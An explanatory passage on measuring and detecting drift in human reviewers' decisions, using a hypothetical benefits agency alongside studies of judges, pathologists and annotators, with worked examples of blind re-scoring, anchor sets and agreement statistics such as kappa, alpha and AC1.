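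The weights may also depend on who is being judged. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), a study of judges in Pennsylvania, cites research finding that Kentucky judges using a bail tool ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A judge's overall override rate would not show this difference.

### Bail decisions in Houston

Real cases do not come with risk scores, so it is hard to tell how far apart decision-makers are. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied this in 21 magistrate judges in Harris County, Texas. The judges decided whether people charged with the more serious misdemeanours could go free on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance. In 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, the same judge treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for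 two different judges.

No two judges had decided the same case, so the researchers matched similar cases. They took one judge's case, then picked a similar case from the same judge and another from a different judge. They measured similarity as a distance across the recorded facts, giving extra weight to important ones such as age and type of offence. They drew about 1,000 of these sets of three for each pair of judges.

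Cases that look the same in the data may differ in ways that affect the judge's decision. The researchers describe two family assaults of the same legal class in which the judge granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the assaults differed in how violent they were, which the data did not record. Missing details like this should lower both percentages, so they alone do not explain the gap between them. Differences in caseload might explain some of it. When the researchers trained a program to predict the judge from the facts of a case, it scored 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for random guessing. The facts recorded by the county therefore differed somewhat from judge to judge, and unrecorded details may have differed too.

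The 76% figure probably overstates how consistent each judge was. Before matching cases, the researchers excluded the roughly 18% in which none of their simple models of a judge could predict that judge's decision. They read 100 of these cases and traced every one to a form error or to information missing from the data. That is a fair reason to distrust those records, but the method also discards decisions that depart from a judge's usual pattern.

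The judges refused bond in 82.5% of cases. Two judges who refused that share at random would agree 71% of the time, so 76% is only a little better than chance and 55% is well below it. Manchanda and colleagues call 55% close to random guessing, which would be right if judges granted half of the bonds. It is hard to believe that judges who apply the same law would agree less often than chance. The sampling may partly explain the low figure, because a judge with few cases and a high grant rate counted as much as a busy one, but the paper does not settle this. The 21-point gap between the two rates is better evidence that the judge affects the decision than either rate is of how consistent the judges were.

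The study gives more direct evidence that the judges weighed facts differently. Age was important in the models of all 21 judges and the number of warrants in 19, but family assault in only nine. Models of Judge 16 were wrong about 6% of the time on that judge's own cases and much more often on those of Judges 1 and 8. For defendants aged 24 or under, the models of Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions in 94% of cases, compared with about 56% for defendants of all ages. (The researchers had trained these models to treat granted and refused bonds as equally common, so the judges themselves may disagree less often.)

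None of this shows that the judges drifted. The study pools five years of decisions, and judges who had always differed by the same amount would have produced the same results.

### Coming to think like a colleague

A colleague's second opinion can expose drift if the colleague has not drifted too. In *Good role models?*, a video study of how parents brush their teeth, one examiner coded the brushing movements after passing a strict calibration test. Another calibrated examiner then coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the first examiner's codes, and the comparison clearly showed that the first examiner had drifted. If the two had spent the previous months deciding together how to code difficult videos, they might have drifted in the same direction and still agreed perfectly.

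People who work together, compare answers and talk over hard cases come to share a private standard that differs from the written one. Researchers who study behaviour call this consensual drift. It is a form of collective drift in which members influence one another, so it can happen even when the cases and workload stay the same.

Higher agreement within groups than between them is a sign that a team's decision boundaries have separated. Behaviorist Book Club's *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment* summarises a 1977 experiment in which Kent and colleagues found this pattern among people recording behaviour. They also varied whether the observers knew about a check and whether a supervisor was in the room. If an agency has two offices, each might score well on its own agreement check even though a claimant's result depends on which office handles the claim.

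Other experiments from the 1970s show that observers depart from the written standard, but don't show whether they do so in the same way. In Reid's *Reliability assessment of observation data* (1970), every observer became markedly less accurate once she thought nobody could check her work. Taplin and Reid reported an average drop of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of secret checks. These results compare each observer with a fixed reference, so the drop could occur even if each observer made a different kind of mistake.

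*Measuring the reliability of observational data* comes closer to showing a shared shift. When the observers did not know about the checks, they consistently recorded less disruptive behaviour than either of the two assessors, even though the assessors were using different versions of the rules. The observers may have come to share a more lenient idea of what counts as disruptive, or they may have missed some disruptive behaviour because they were paying less attention.

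A group can also take its standard from whoever trained it. In Taplin and Reid's experiment, a professor and two graduate students each trained six observers, and the professor's group was the least reliable throughout. Taplin and Reid suggest that the professor, who had run the first study of drift, may somehow have conveyed an expectation that the observers would get worse. With so few observers, this is a guess, but it is a reason not to have one senior reviewer both train everyone and judge the results.

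In *Applying the Vertically Integrated Project Model to Youth-Inclusive Social Media Coding*, Dou, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) give a first-hand account of coding 300 YouTube videos about Zyn nicotine pouches. Two school students, two undergraduates and two faculty members worked in fixed pairs over six rounds. Members of each pair coded separately and then discussed their differences. One faculty member said afterwards that "you start to think just like them. You don't think of the codebook." An undergraduate also described trying to think like her partner. The school students kept notes of rules they had agreed between themselves, such as applying a certain code only if the video showed Zyn.

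Dou and colleagues calculated agreement only within pairs, so a rise could mean either that two people had learned the codebook or that they had learned to match each other. Their evidence for drift is a single group discussion among coders who also co-wrote the paper. Thinking alike did not produce very high agreement, since the faculty pair's kappa ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 across the rounds. The coders suggested switching partners in future projects. An agency could do that easily, and it would stop pairs from developing their own rules, but frequent switching might also spread one pair's rule through the whole team.

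### Three students and 901 tweets

If colleagues influence each other, people who judge a case side by side should agree more than people who judge it weeks apart. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The researchers then grouped the tweets by the time between each tweet's first and last labels.

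| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

With the version of kappa they used, 0.98 means any two students gave the same label about 98% of the time, and 0.65 means about 72%.

Slow collective drift could produce a difference like this, but not within minutes. If the students' standards had moved together over several weeks, they would have agreed about tweets they labelled at the same moment and disagreed about tweets they labelled weeks apart. But kappa was already down to 0.80 for tweets labelled a few minutes apart, and it was no lower for those labelled several hours apart.

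More likely, the students were not working independently when they labelled those 901 tweets. According to the paper, they worked separately and at different times, and none could see the others' labels. But for a quarter of the tweets, all three students labelled the tweet within a minute of one another. A student typically took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet, so three people working alone would soon have been many tweets apart. They had probably started together and kept the same pace, perhaps in the same room.

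Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the high agreement to a "shared annotation context", in which the students had similar energy levels and read borderline tweets in similar ways. Talking to each other would also have produced high agreement, and the timestamps cannot rule it out. The researchers also say that the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous in Setswana political commentary, which makes 98% agreement between independent readers harder to believe.

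The figure of 0.65 may reflect fatigue as well as the gap between labels. The time between first and last label averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, so most of the long gaps come from the end of the project. By then the students had exams coming, and two of them were giving the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would have helped to separate the two effects.

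Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that labellers finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in live sessions, which they think could bring kappa close to 0.98. Live sessions would be a poor way for the agency to measure agreement, because each claimant's file goes to one reviewer working alone. Two reviewers who agree in a live session may not agree when one decides in March and the other in October.

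### A team that accepts every recommendation

Reviewers who never meet can still drift together, because they all see the same system's recommendations. Suppose the system recommends a hold on 20% of claims and all six reviewers confirm whatever it recommends. Any two of them agree on every claim and kappa is 1, even if half of the recommended holds are wrong. Kappa's correction for chance does not help, because it discounts only the agreement expected if reviewers decided independently of the case, and these reviewers follow recommendations that vary from case to case.

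Partial automation bias has nearly the same effect. Suppose two reviewers, using their own judgment, would each hold 20% of claims and would agree with each other, and with the system, on 80%. Then each starts to confirm nine in ten recommendations without reading the file, independently of the other. On 81% of claims neither reads the file, so they agree because both confirm the system's recommendation. On the other 19% at least one of them reads it, and they agree four times out of five. Their agreement rises from 80% to 96%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.88. A manager might mistake this for improvement, although neither reviewer would now open the file for about four in five wrong recommendations.

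A drop in overrides can be a warning sign. These two reviewers used to override the system on 20% of claims and now override it on 2%. But overrides would also become rare, and agreement would rise, if the system had become much more accurate.

Reviewers who ignore a tool will not converge on its advice. In 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a tool that advised judges when to seek more information before sentencing, usually a report on the defendant. Its designers expected it to reduce the large differences between counties in how often judges ordered these reports. Pruss interviewed 15 judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to take part, and those who did probably knew more about such tools than most judges. The tool could not make these judges' decisions more alike, but any agreement among them came from their own judgment.

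To find out how much of its reviewers' agreement comes from their own judgment, the agency would have to hide the recommendation and ask them to decide some of the claims again.

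## Re-scoring past decisions blind

Blind re-scoring can show the benefits agency whether its reviewers would decide last spring's claims the same way today. Most of the effort goes into making the second decision a fair repeat of the first.

### Putting an old claim back in the queue

Suppose the agency wants to re-score some of last spring's claims in October, and the claim of the cleaner with the late overtime is among them. Its staff would take six steps, in this order:

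1. Choose the claims at random from everything the reviewers decided in the period.
2. Restore each file as it stood when the first reviewer opened it, including the recommendation the system gave at the time.
3. Remove the first decision, the reviewer's name, the date of the decision and the one-line reason.
4. Fix which version of the rules applies.
5. Place the claim in the live queue with nothing to mark it as a repeat.
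6. Record the new decision beside the old one, and keep it from reaching the claimant.

By October the cleaner's file may contain a letter in which her employer confirms the late overtime. A reviewer who reads that letter has better evidence than the first reviewer had, so comparing their decisions is a poor test for drift. In *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning* (Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues, 2025), staff at two American clinics rated how long each patient's psychosis had gone untreated, and they went back to ambiguous cases after a month because more information might have come in. This practice was sensible there, but it would spoil a drift check, because a rating that changes on new information doesn't show that the staff changed their standard.

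Removing the first decision means removing its traces too. A payment letter in the file reveals that the agency paid, and an appeal suggests it held the payment. Dates are harder, because February's payslips look odd in a claim that arrives in October. The agency could move every date in the copy forward by the same number of months, but then the benefit rates may no longer match the year. If late claims and backlogs are common, old payslips won't stand out and the agency can leave the dates alone.

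Using the same version of the rules for both scorings keeps a policy change from being mistaken for drift. For example, the rules for grading prostate cancer under a microscope changed in 2005. According to *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System*, the changes included moving fused glands from pattern 3 to pattern 4 on a five-step scale, and individual cells from pattern 3 to pattern 5. A pathologist who applies the new rules to a slide she graded in 1995 may raise its grade even if she sees exactly what she saw then.

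If the agency had changed its own rule in June, it could ask a reviewer to apply the spring version to the cleaner's claim. But that would tell her the claim was a repeat, and after months of using the new rule she might not be able to ignore it. It is simpler to leave out claims that the two versions would decide differently.

Repeats need to be unmarked because people work differently when they know someone is checking, as Taplin and Reid's students did. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes the same precaution in a system where language models and human reviewers judge how well AI agents handle customers' conversations with businesses. To measure the human reviewers, the operators add cases with reference labels to the live queue unannounced. The agency can fairly tell its reviewers that some files are repeats,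 as long as the reviewers can't tell which ones.

The last step needs some programming. If the reviewer holds the cleaner's claim in October, the agency's software must not stop the cleaner's rent.

### Which claims, and how many

Re-scoring needs to include paid claims as well as held ones, even though holds do the most visible harm, because a held claim can only change to paid. Suppose a reviewer's boundary has not moved, but she changes her decision on 10 of every 100 claims through ordinary inconsistency. Of the 20 claims she first held, she now pays five, and of the 80 she first paid, she now holds five. If the agency re-scored only the 20 holds, it would find five changes, all towards leniency, and might conclude that she had drifted.

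A random sample of all claims avoids this but consists mostly of easy ones. Suppose borderline claims make up 10% of all claims, and the first and second decisions differ on 40% of them, compared with 5% of the rest. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 borderline claims, so the agency could estimate their disagreement rate only to within about 21 percentage points. The agency might instead draw 100 borderline claims and 100 others, which narrows that margin to about 10 points. It needs to define "borderline" by something fixed before the reviewer decided, such as the size of the income gap.

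In those 200 claims, the agency finds 40 disagreements among the borderline ones and five among the others. If it simply pools them, it gets 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. That figure treats borderline claims as half of the reviewers' work. To get the true rate, the agency has to weight each group by its share of the volume:

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 5% = 4% + 4.5% = 8.5%

An unweighted figure is especially misleading when the agency tracks it over time. If next quarter's sample contained 150 borderline claims and 50 others, the pooled rate would rise to 31% even though no reviewer had changed. The weighted rate would stay at 8.5%. Oversampling gives the agency more data on borderline claims, where a shift in the boundary would show first, but it doesn't make the overall rate more precise. With 200 claims, the margin of error is about 4 points with or without oversampling.

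For a simple random sample, the number of claims depends on the expected disagreement rate p and the margin of error d that the agency will accept, with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a disagreement rate of about 12% to within 4 points, the agency needs about 254 claims (1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.04²). At 14 minutes each, they would take one person 59 hours, or roughly eight and a half working days. The same precision for each of its six reviewers requires 1,524 claims and about 51 working days. Accepting a margin of 8 points reduces this to 64 claims per reviewer, or about 13 days in all.

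Many research teams re-score far fewer cases, which makes their agreement figures less precise. In *Good role models?*, the study of parents brushing their teeth, the second examiner checked ten videos, one of which showed a parent brushing in a very ambiguous way. The two examiners' agreement on vertical movements was 0.64 with that video and 0.96 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### The same reviewer, a colleague or an anchor set

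The agency can give an old claim to the reviewer who first decided it, to one of her colleagues, or to the whole team as part of an anchor set. The table shows what each choice can reveal.

| Who decides the claim again | What the agency compares | What it can detect | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reviewer | Her decisions in January and July | Drift in that reviewer | A boundary that was wrong from the start |
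| A colleague | Two people's decisions on last week's claims | Team divergence | Collective drift |
| The whole team, on an anchor set | The team's decisions and the reference decisions | Collective drift | Mistakes in the reference decisions |

When a reviewer decides her own January claims again in July, the agency compares her only with herself, so differences between colleagues cannot affect the result. If all six reviewers do this and all have become stricter, the agency will also notice the collective drift. However, it can detect drift only in people who already worked there in January, and only relative to the standard they held then.

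A second decision by a colleague is the quickest check to organise, since it can be made the day after the first, but it doesn't show which of the two people drifted. *Good role models?* concluded that the first examiner had drifted, so the colleague coded every parent's brushing movements again, and a third examiner checked ten of the colleague's videos. An agency that finds the same problem also has to review the decisions outside its sample, because a sample that exposes drift does not correct them.

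An anchor set also works for reviewers who joined after the agency made it and have no earlier decisions of their own to re-score.

Trend scoring, which Donoghue and Sgammato study, uses old answers as an anchor set and the earlier markers' scores as the reference. NAEP, a programme that tests samples of American pupils, and TIMSS, an international comparison of mathematics and science, both use it because they report whether pupils' results have risen or fallen since the previous round. Suppose pupils earned credit on 60% of written answers in one round and 64% in the next. If the new markers give credit on 63% of the old answers, about three of the four points come from more lenient marking. Few of the earlier markers need to be available, so the method suits organisations with high staff turnover. However, it only measures how the new markers differ from the earlier ones, so more lenient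 marking may be an improvement if the earlier markers were too strict.

### Prostate slides read again after a decade

Glass slides keep for decades, so pathologists have repeated decisions after much longer intervals than any agency is likely to try. They grade prostate cancer by the patterns its glands form and add two pattern grades to get a Gleason score. Higher scores mean a more aggressive cancer. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of whether the mildest of these growths should still be called cancer, covers four studies, led by Albertsen, Smith, Chism and Swanson, in which pathologists re-read old slides without seeing the original scores.

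| Study | First reading | Second reading | Slides | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albertsen (2005) | 1990–1992 | 2002–2004, one specialist | 454 biopsies first scored 6 | 38% | 5% |
| Smith (2002) | 1989–1991 | 2000, the same two specialists | 23 biopsies | 35% | 9% |
| Chism (2003) | 1987–1993 | 1998, one pathologist | 23 biopsies first scored 6 | 74% | 9% |
| Swanson (2020) | 1985–1995 | Date not given, one specialist | 499 surgical specimens | 66% | 3% |

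In every study, many more scores rose than fell on the second reading. The review cites this as clear evidence of drift over time, but the studies differ in what they compared.

Smith's is the only study in which the same people read the slides twice, so it is the only direct evidence that individual pathologists changed, but it is very small. The two specialists raised the scores of eight biopsies and lowered two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in nine. They also raised the scores of two of 15 surgical specimens and lowered none, which strengthens the case a little.

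In Albertsen's much larger study, one specialist re-scored slides in 2002–2004 that an unspecified number of pathologists had scored a decade earlier. That specialist might have been stricter than they were. This is less likely because, according to a UConn Health news release, two other pathologists looked at samples of the slides and also gave higher scores than the original ones. All three were reading in the 2000s, so the result is good evidence that the standard had moved between the two periods, though it can't show whether any one person's standard had.

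Albertsen and Chism's figures also cover only slides that first scored 6, which raises the same problem as re-scoring only held claims. If most of the slides in the collection deserved more than a 6, ordinary error would make a second reader raise more of these scores than she lowered. Smith and Swanson counted all their slides and still found mostly increases.

The 2005 change in the grading rules cannot explain the results of Albertsen, Smith or Chism, because their pathologists had finished re-reading by then. It may well explain part of Swanson's results, which were published in 2020, but without a date for the second reading we cannot separate the effect of the new rules from a shift in the pathologists' own standard.

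To explain the shift, Albertsen suggests in the news release that pathologists may have become reluctant to give low biopsy scores because they often had to raise them after surgery, when they could examine the whole tumour. He also points out that the relabelling distorts survival statistics. When milder cancers move into a higher category, patients in that category appear to live longer, although nobody's treatment has improved. Similarly, if the agency's reviewers began to hold weaker cases, a smaller share of held claims would turn out to be unsound, and a manager might wrongly infer that claimants had become more honest.

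### How long a reviewer needs to forget

A reviewer who remembers a claim is likely to repeat her earlier decision, which makes her look more consistent than she is. Smith's two pathologists re-scored their slides after about ten years. *Good role models?* relied on a gap of 12 to 13 weeks to limit bias in an examiner who had inspected some of the parents' teeth before he coded videos of their brushing. Neither study tested whether its gap was long enough, so these intervals are examples of practice, not proof that three months is enough.

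How quickly a reviewer forgets a file also depends on how unusual it is. A reviewer who decides 30 claims a day will soon forget most of them, but she may remember a claim for housing support for a canal boat for years. The agency can leave such claims out, or ask her at the end of a round which files she recognised and see whether the result changes without them. Asking after each file would tell her that it was a repeat. The problem doesn't arise when the claim is re-scored by a colleague who has never seen it.

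Waiting longer also lets the interval cover the period in which drift might occur. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models have filled research papers with needless uses of "rather than". Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses as legitimate or annoying, in two batches on different days, without knowing whether a use came from a 2019 or a 2026 paper. Because such judgments can drift, the team hid repeats in each batch, so that each annotator saw 40 early items again later under new identifiers.

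The first annotator kept the same label for 61 of 80 repeats, and the second for 67 of 80. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so the changes in each direction nearly balanced. The second changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few to show a trend. Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The repeats therefore gave little sign of drift in either annotator.

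But the second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, while the rate stayed flat within each batch. Every repeated item appeared in the same batch as its original, so the repeats can't show whether the annotator's standard changed or the second batch contained more annoying sentences. Repeating a few items from the first batch in the second would have helped to settle this.

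The agency could benefit from repeating cases after both short and long intervals. Repeats after two or three weeks show how inconsistent a reviewer is when her standard has had little time to change, although remembering her earlier decisions may make her seem more consistent than she is. Repeats after six months show the same inconsistency plus any drift. If she changes 10% of her decisions after three weeks and 11% after six months, there is little evidence of drift, unless the later changes mostly go in one direction, which an analyst can test.

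### Anchor sets age

Memory is a bigger problem for anchor sets, because reviewers who see the same 60 claims every quarter will start to recognise them and may tell one another the answers. The claims also become less typical over time. If more people now earn their living through several delivery apps at once, a set from three years ago may contain no such claimant. When the rules change, some of the reference decisions also become wrong.

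Renewing the set solves these problems but can introduce new drift. Luo and Gao describe using two sets. Operators test human reviewers on a set that they keep renewing with some of the cases in which experts settled disagreements between the reviewers and the automated judge. They test each new version of the automated judge on a separate, fixed set. Luo and Gao add that the reference labels also need version numbers and repeated audits, since experts revised some of them while reviewing disagreements.

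Adding disputed cases to the set makes it harder with each renewal, so reviewers' scores may fall even if they decide as well as before. Current experts also supply the new reference decisions, and if they have drifted along with the team, their decisions will match the reviewers' and the agency won't detect the drift. A fixed set protects against this but becomes outdated.

The agency could do some of each by replacing only part of its set at a time. Every six months it might retire 15 of the 60 claims and add 15 new ones. For that one round, the reviewers would decide all 75. Their decisions on the 45 claims that stay show whether the team has drifted. Comparing scores on the 15 outgoing and 15 incoming claims shows how much of any change in the overall score comes from the new claims being harder. The experts should also decide some of the old anchor claims again, blind, because their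 judgments can drift too.

Perfect agreement with a reference can be a reason for suspicion. Late in Luo and Gao's study, the human reviewers' labels came to match the audit labels on every measure. Luo and Gao say that the reviewers' accuracy had become impossible to measure, and that nobody should report a figure for it after that point. One possible explanation for the match is that the auditors and reviewers were no longer judging independently.

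### With the recommendation visible, and without it

When the agency re-scores a claim to look for drift, the reviewer should see the same recommendation the first reviewer saw. If the agency hides it, nobody can tell whether a changed decision resulted from the passage of time or the missing recommendation. The restored file should include the original recommendation because today's version of the system might recommend something different.

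Hiding the system's recommendation is a separate test that measures how much it influences the reviewer. The agency randomly divides claims into two groups and shows her the recommendation for only one. Suppose that in January her decisions differ from the system's recommendations on 14% of claims when she can see them and 20% when she can't. By July the figures are 4% and 20%. If her decisions without the recommendation also match her January decisions, her own judgment has stayed the same and she has come to rely more on the system. If those decisions have changed too, either her boundary or her ability to tell claims apart has changed. An agency that first hides the recommendation in July will have no January figure for comparison.

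The system's recommendation is evidence, so its influence on reviewers isn't automatically bad. To judge that influence, the agency needs reference decisions. For example, an anchor set might contain 100 claims, with the system's recommendation wrong for 30 and right for 70.

| | Wrong recommendations (30) | Right recommendations (70) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 24 decided correctly | 58 decided correctly | 82 |
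| Recommendation visible | 15 decided correctly | 68 decided correctly | 83 |

The totals are nearly the same, but the reviewer misses half of the system's mistakes when she can see the recommendation, compared with a fifth when she can't. The totals also need weighting, because the set contains far more wrong recommendations than real work does. If 4% of the system's live recommendations are wrong, she would be right on about 95% of live claims with the recommendation and 83% without it. That is a strong argument for showing it to her, but overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a reviewer contributes, because she would be right 96% of the time if she confirmed every recommendation without checking the claim. The agency employs her largely to find the 4% that are wrong, and she finds fewer of them when she can see the recommendation.

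Reviewers can also easily tell that a claim without a recommendation is a test. The agency can avoid this by hiding the recommendation on some live claims until the reviewer has entered her own decision, then showing it and letting her change her mind. The agency gets an independent judgment, and the claimant still benefits from the system's check.

Luo and Gao use a similar order. The first human reviewer labels a conversation without seeing the automated judge's verdict. A second, stronger reviewer steps in only if the two disagree, and sees both labels and the judge's reasoning. On one of the AI agents they studied, human reviewers alone were right about whether the customer's task was completed in 67.9% of cases, the automated judge alone in 75.6%, and the combined workflow in 82.1%. On another, the human reviewers and the judge were each right 75.0% of the time alone, and the combined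 workflow was right 81.7% of the time. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals for these differences. The combined workflow also had an extra human reviewer, so the gain is not all due to the order in which people saw the verdicts.

### How often to do it

Research teams schedule repeat ratings either by number of cases or by date. In Hazan and colleagues' five-year study of 246 patients at two psychosis clinics, raters trained on written and video vignettes drawn from past patients, and rated vignettes again after every 20 new patients at each clinic. Raters from both sites also met once a year to reduce drift. If the clinics had equal numbers of patients, each would have repeated the ratings about every ten months.

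Johnson, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial to compare the effects of time-restricted eating*, plan monthly reviews for a trial of two diets in people with bipolar disorder. Staff will check whether raters agree on randomly selected interview recordings, and retrain any rater who has drifted. Recordings make this easier because nobody has to reconstruct what the first rater saw, but they cannot show whether the two raters would have asked the same questions.

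Luo and Gao's operators tested their human reviewers against reference cases every two weeks, and moved reviewers to different work more than 70 times as a result. On one product, reviewers caught 58% of failed conversations before an investigation into falling quality and 80% after it. Luo and Gao caution that this was a recovery from an incident, not a controlled test. Scores were unusually low when the investigation began, so they might have risen somewhat without it.

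The clinics' rule would not suit the agency, where a reviewer decides 20 claims in less than a day. Adding a few repeats every day would work better than running an occasional large exercise, because the repeats are harder to notice and cover busy weeks as well as quiet ones. If each of the six reviewers receives one repeat a day, hidden among her 30 claims, the agency collects 30 a week and reaches 254 repeats in under nine weeks. This takes about 3% of the reviewers' time. Each reviewer needs 13 weeks to complete the 64 repeats required for a rough individual figure, so the agency could report on the team every two months but on individuals only once a quarter.

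## Calculating agreement between reviewers

Suppose the benefits agency draws 200 claims at random from those that one reviewer decided last month, and a colleague decides them again blind. Because the sample is random, the agency can use the counts as they stand. (If it had oversampled borderline claims, it would first have to weight them.)

| | Colleague holds | Colleague pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
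| First reviewer holds | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| First reviewer pays | 6 | 146 | 152 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

Statisticians have proposed several ways to turn such a table into one number. These methods differ mainly in how much agreement they attribute to chance.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The two reviewers made the same decision on 30 + 146 = 176 of the 200 claims, so their percent agreement is 88%. For the other 24 claimants, the result depended on which reviewer decided the claim.

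However, most claims are paid, so two reviewers would often agree even if neither read the files. The first reviewer holds 24% of the claims and her colleague holds 18%. If each chose which claims to hold at random, they would both hold 0.24 × 0.18 = 4.3% of claims and both pay 0.76 × 0.82 = 62.3%, so they would agree on 66.6%.

The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist who published it in 1960. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance, it is:

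κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.880 − 0.666) / (1 − 0.666) = 0.64

Pe, the agreement expected by chance, comes from a model of how people would decide if the agreement of interest were absent, not from observation. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that the word "chance" can obscure this. Different models give different coefficients from the same table.

### Other models of chance

Cohen's model uses each reviewer's own hold rate. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, assumes that both reviewers have the same underlying rate, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains. It therefore uses the average of their hold rates, 21%. Pe becomes 0.21² + 0.79² = 0.668, and pi is also 0.64.

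Krippendorff's alpha pools the decisions too, but starts from disagreement. Do is the observed share of disagreements, 12%. De is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from all 400 in the table would differ. There are 84 holds and 316 payments, so:

De = 2 × 84 × 316 / (400 × 399) = 0.333

α = 1 − Do / De = 1 − 0.12 / 0.333 = 0.64

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language research, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two people label everything. This is only approximately true, and the two measures differ more when the reviewers' hold rates differ. For the pair of reviewers who came to hold 30% and 10% of the same 100 claims, kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38. Kappa is higher because its estimate of chance agreement is lower when reviewers have different hold rates, which partly offsets the effect of their disagreement on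 the score. Alpha is the better choice for the agency because its reviewers are supposed to apply the same rule.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a quite different model. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that people agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that only some decisions are guesses. The calculation for the agency's table has three steps:

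1. A guess between two options matches the other person's decision half the time.
2. If everyone guessed, about half of all claims would be held. The further the pooled hold rate p is from half, the less guessing there can have been. Gwet estimates the share of claims on which someone guessed as 4p(1 − p), which is 4 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.66 here.
3. Multiplying the two gives Pe = 2p(1 − p) = 0.33.

The coefficient, called AC1, then has the same form as kappa:

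AC1 = (0.880 − 0.332) / (1 − 0.332) = 0.82

Both 0.64 and 0.82 are correct results for the same 200 claims. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values cannot be compared with AC1 values, so an agency that switches from one to the other has to recalculate its old figures.

### How far the figures could be wrong

Another 200 claims would have given somewhat different counts. A simple approximation to kappa's standard error treats Pe as known:

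standard error ≈ √(Po(1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe) = 0.023 / 0.334 = 0.069

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.14, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.78. Gwet's paper gives a longer formula that also allows for error in Pe. It produces an interval of 0.51 to 0.77 here, and 0.75 to 0.89 for AC1. The interval for percent agreement is 88% plus or minus 4.5 points.

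With these margins, kappas from two separate quarterly samples of this size would need to differ by about 0.18 before a manager could rule out sampling error at the usual significance level. A fall from 0.64 to 0.55 would be weak evidence that the reviewers were agreeing less.

With small samples, the longer formula can itself be badly wrong. Gwet simulated two people looking for a trait that 95% of cases had. With 20 cases, the real variance of kappa was nearly five times the formula's average estimate, so a confidence interval based on that formula would usually have been far too narrow. With 100 cases, the average estimate was close to the real variance.

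The intervals also account only for the random selection of claims. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, notes that the usual formulas ignore the random selection of raters. This doesn't matter if the agency wants to know only about these two people, but an interval for reviewers in general, including next year's recruits, would have to be wider.

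### Which reviewer is stricter

The first reviewer alone held 18 claims, and her colleague alone held six. If they had the same bar and differed only through ordinary inconsistency around it, each disputed claim would be equally likely to go either way, like 24 tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 0.023

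C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k claims out of 24. This calculation, called the exact McNemar test, ignores the 176 claims on which the reviewers agreed because they contain no information about who is stricter. The result is fairly good evidence that the first reviewer holds claims more readily. Her hold rate is six percentage points higher than her colleague's, with a 95% interval from about one point to 11.

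Kappa does not show the direction of the disputes. If the 24 disputes had split 12 to 12, percent agreement would still be 88%, and kappa would be 0.638 instead of 0.640. If all 24 had gone one way, kappa would have risen to 0.646, although the reviewers' thresholds would then be furthest apart. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* describes the general pattern that, when two pairs of reviewers have equal agreement, the pair with more similar rates can have the lower kappa.

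A lopsided split usually suggests that the reviewers have different bars, but carelessness can also cause it. Suppose the colleague decides every claim correctly and the first reviewer makes the opposite decision on a random 12% of files. She would wrongly hold about 20 of the 164 claims her colleague pays, and wrongly pay about four of the 36 her colleague holds. Most of her random mistakes are holds because most claims deserve payment. The agency can tell the two causes apart by reading the disputed files. If nearly all are borderline, with small income gaps, the reviewers probably have different bars. If some show no gap or other reason for doubt, the first reviewer is probably making careless mistakes.

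An even split in the direction of disagreements suggests that the reviewers are inconsistent or that they weigh the same facts differently. If they weigh facts differently, the claims that each reviewer held and the other did not should have something in common. Having each reviewer re-score some of her own claims also helps distinguish the two explanations, because an inconsistent reviewer also disagrees with her own earlier scores.

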